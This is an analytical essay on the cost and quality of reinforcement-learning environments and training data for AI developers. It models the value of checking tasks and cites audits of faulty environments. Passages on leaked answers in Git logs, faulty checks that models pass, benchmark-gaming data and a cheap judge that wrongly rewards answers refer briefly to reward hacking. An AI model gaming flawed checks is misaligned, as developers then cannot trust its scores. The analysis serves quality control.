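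Total spending has grown quickly. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Handshake, another supplier, estimates that yearly spending on human data by several leading AI companies is close to $1 billion (黄, 2026, *本周AI项目推荐｜智能知识、Copula Lab、UniPat…谁在给中国模型造后训练数据与考场？*). The six largest Chinese developers reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That figure comes from entrepreneurs who heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it doesn't separate environments from other labelling work.

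Computing power still costs far more than environments. Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026, lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of the year, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company's future compute commitments total about $800 billion. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments over a year. If it did, half of that would equal 5.6% of the compute bill for those six months. The comparison is rough because the compute bill presumably includes serving customers as well as training.

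### A budget for 1,000 tasks

The cost of compute affects how much a developer should pay for a task. Mechanize, a company that builds and sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. Mechanize benefits from a high estimate, because it makes expensive tasks look more reasonable. If the estimate is right, a task bought for $500 costs $2,900 in total, and the purchase price is only about a sixth of that.

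A developer who buys 1,000 such tasks spends $2.9 million. If 10% of the tasks are defective and contribute nothing, $290,000 is wasted. Suppose the developer can halve the number of defects by paying $200 more per task for checking. The waste then falls to $155,000, for 50 defective tasks at $3,100 each. That saves $135,000, but the checks cost $200,000.

The checks aren't worth buying on that comparison, but it counts the $200 spent on each remaining bad task twice, as waste and as part of the cost of checking. A better comparison is the cost of getting the same number of sound tasks with and without checks. With checks, 950 sound tasks cost $3.10 million. Without them, the developer would need to buy about 1,056 tasks to get 950 sound ones, for $3.06 million. The checks therefore cost about $39,000 more and keep about 56 additional bad tasks out of training, at about $700 each. They are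 worth buying if a bad task does at least that much harm to the model.

The answer depends heavily on the share of tasks that are defective. This table keeps the assumption that $200 per task halves it:

| Defective without checks | Cost per sound task, unchecked | Cost per sound task, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,222 | $3,263 |
| 25% | $3,867 | $3,543 |
| 55% | $6,444 | $4,276 |
| Two thirds | $8,700 | $4,650 |

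When more than about 12% of tasks are bad, the checks save more than they cost, even if bad tasks do no harm. Anthropic's audit flagged more than 10% of its production environments, which is close to that threshold. Public collections are well above it. The audit of SWE-Gym found faulty checks in 55% of tasks. 硅星人 cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, in which 59.4% of 138 problems had serious defects. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with MiMo-V2.6 leaked information through their Git logs, which record changes to the code. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit environments for Chinese developers, so they have a stake in the problem, but others can easily confirm a leak of this kind.

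A defective task can waste far less than $2,400 of compute, though. SWE-Gym's faulty tasks were more common among those the model never solved, and a developer can drop such tasks after a few attempts. If the average waste per bad task is lower, the checks save less. But dropping unsolved tasks doesn't remove the faulty ones that the model sometimes passes, which do more harm.

That harm is hard to price, but Anthropic's rollback of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer can lose days of training to faulty environments. If the 56 extra bad tasks raise the chance of having to repeat a $4 million run by one percentage point, the expected loss is $40,000, slightly more than the checks cost. For a developer with large training runs, even a small amount of harm is enough to justify checking.

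### Whether the money buys quality

A higher price doesn't guarantee better work. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of the Chinese data market, describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price per item had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Contractors did the first 5% of the items carefully and padded out the rest. A buyer who inspected only the start of the delivery would have been satisfied, but a random sample of ten items would have contained nine or ten that were padding.

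Both Chinese reports describe buyers who now test data by *ablation*, which means training a model with and without one supplier's data and comparing the results. These buyers blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. Ablation measures what the developer cares about, but each test needs extra training runs, and a gain of a point or two can be hard to tell from chance. It can also favor the wrong data, because tasks that resemble the benchmark will raise the score whether or not the model has become more useful. Z Finance reports that some suppliers sell data designed to raise benchmark scores in this way.

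Barber and Denain's interviewees, many of whom sell environments, see quality control as the main bottleneck. This seems to conflict with Plesner and colleagues, who found that a cheap judge trained policies almost as well as the best judge they tried. If cheap grading is good enough, it's unclear why developers should pay for quality.

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate the cost of applying criteria from the cost of choosing them. The cheap judges worked from rubrics that experts had written. On RubricBench, judges gained far more from human criteria than most developers could expect to gain from a slightly better judge. No judge, at any price, can fix a task whose prompt omits something the tests require. Agrawal and colleagues argue that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. In their terms, choosing a criterion is judgement, while checking an answer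 against a clear criterion is close to prediction and has become much cheaper.

Criteria may get cheaper too, now that language models can write good rubrics from expert answers, but experts still have to write those answers.

A cheap judge can also ruin the policy, as one did in the study by Plesner and colleagues. A developer who chooses a cheap judge should therefore spend part of the savings on a short test run. After that, extra money is probably better spent on checking tasks and criteria than on a stronger judge, at least until the policy starts producing answers that the current judge wrongly rewards.
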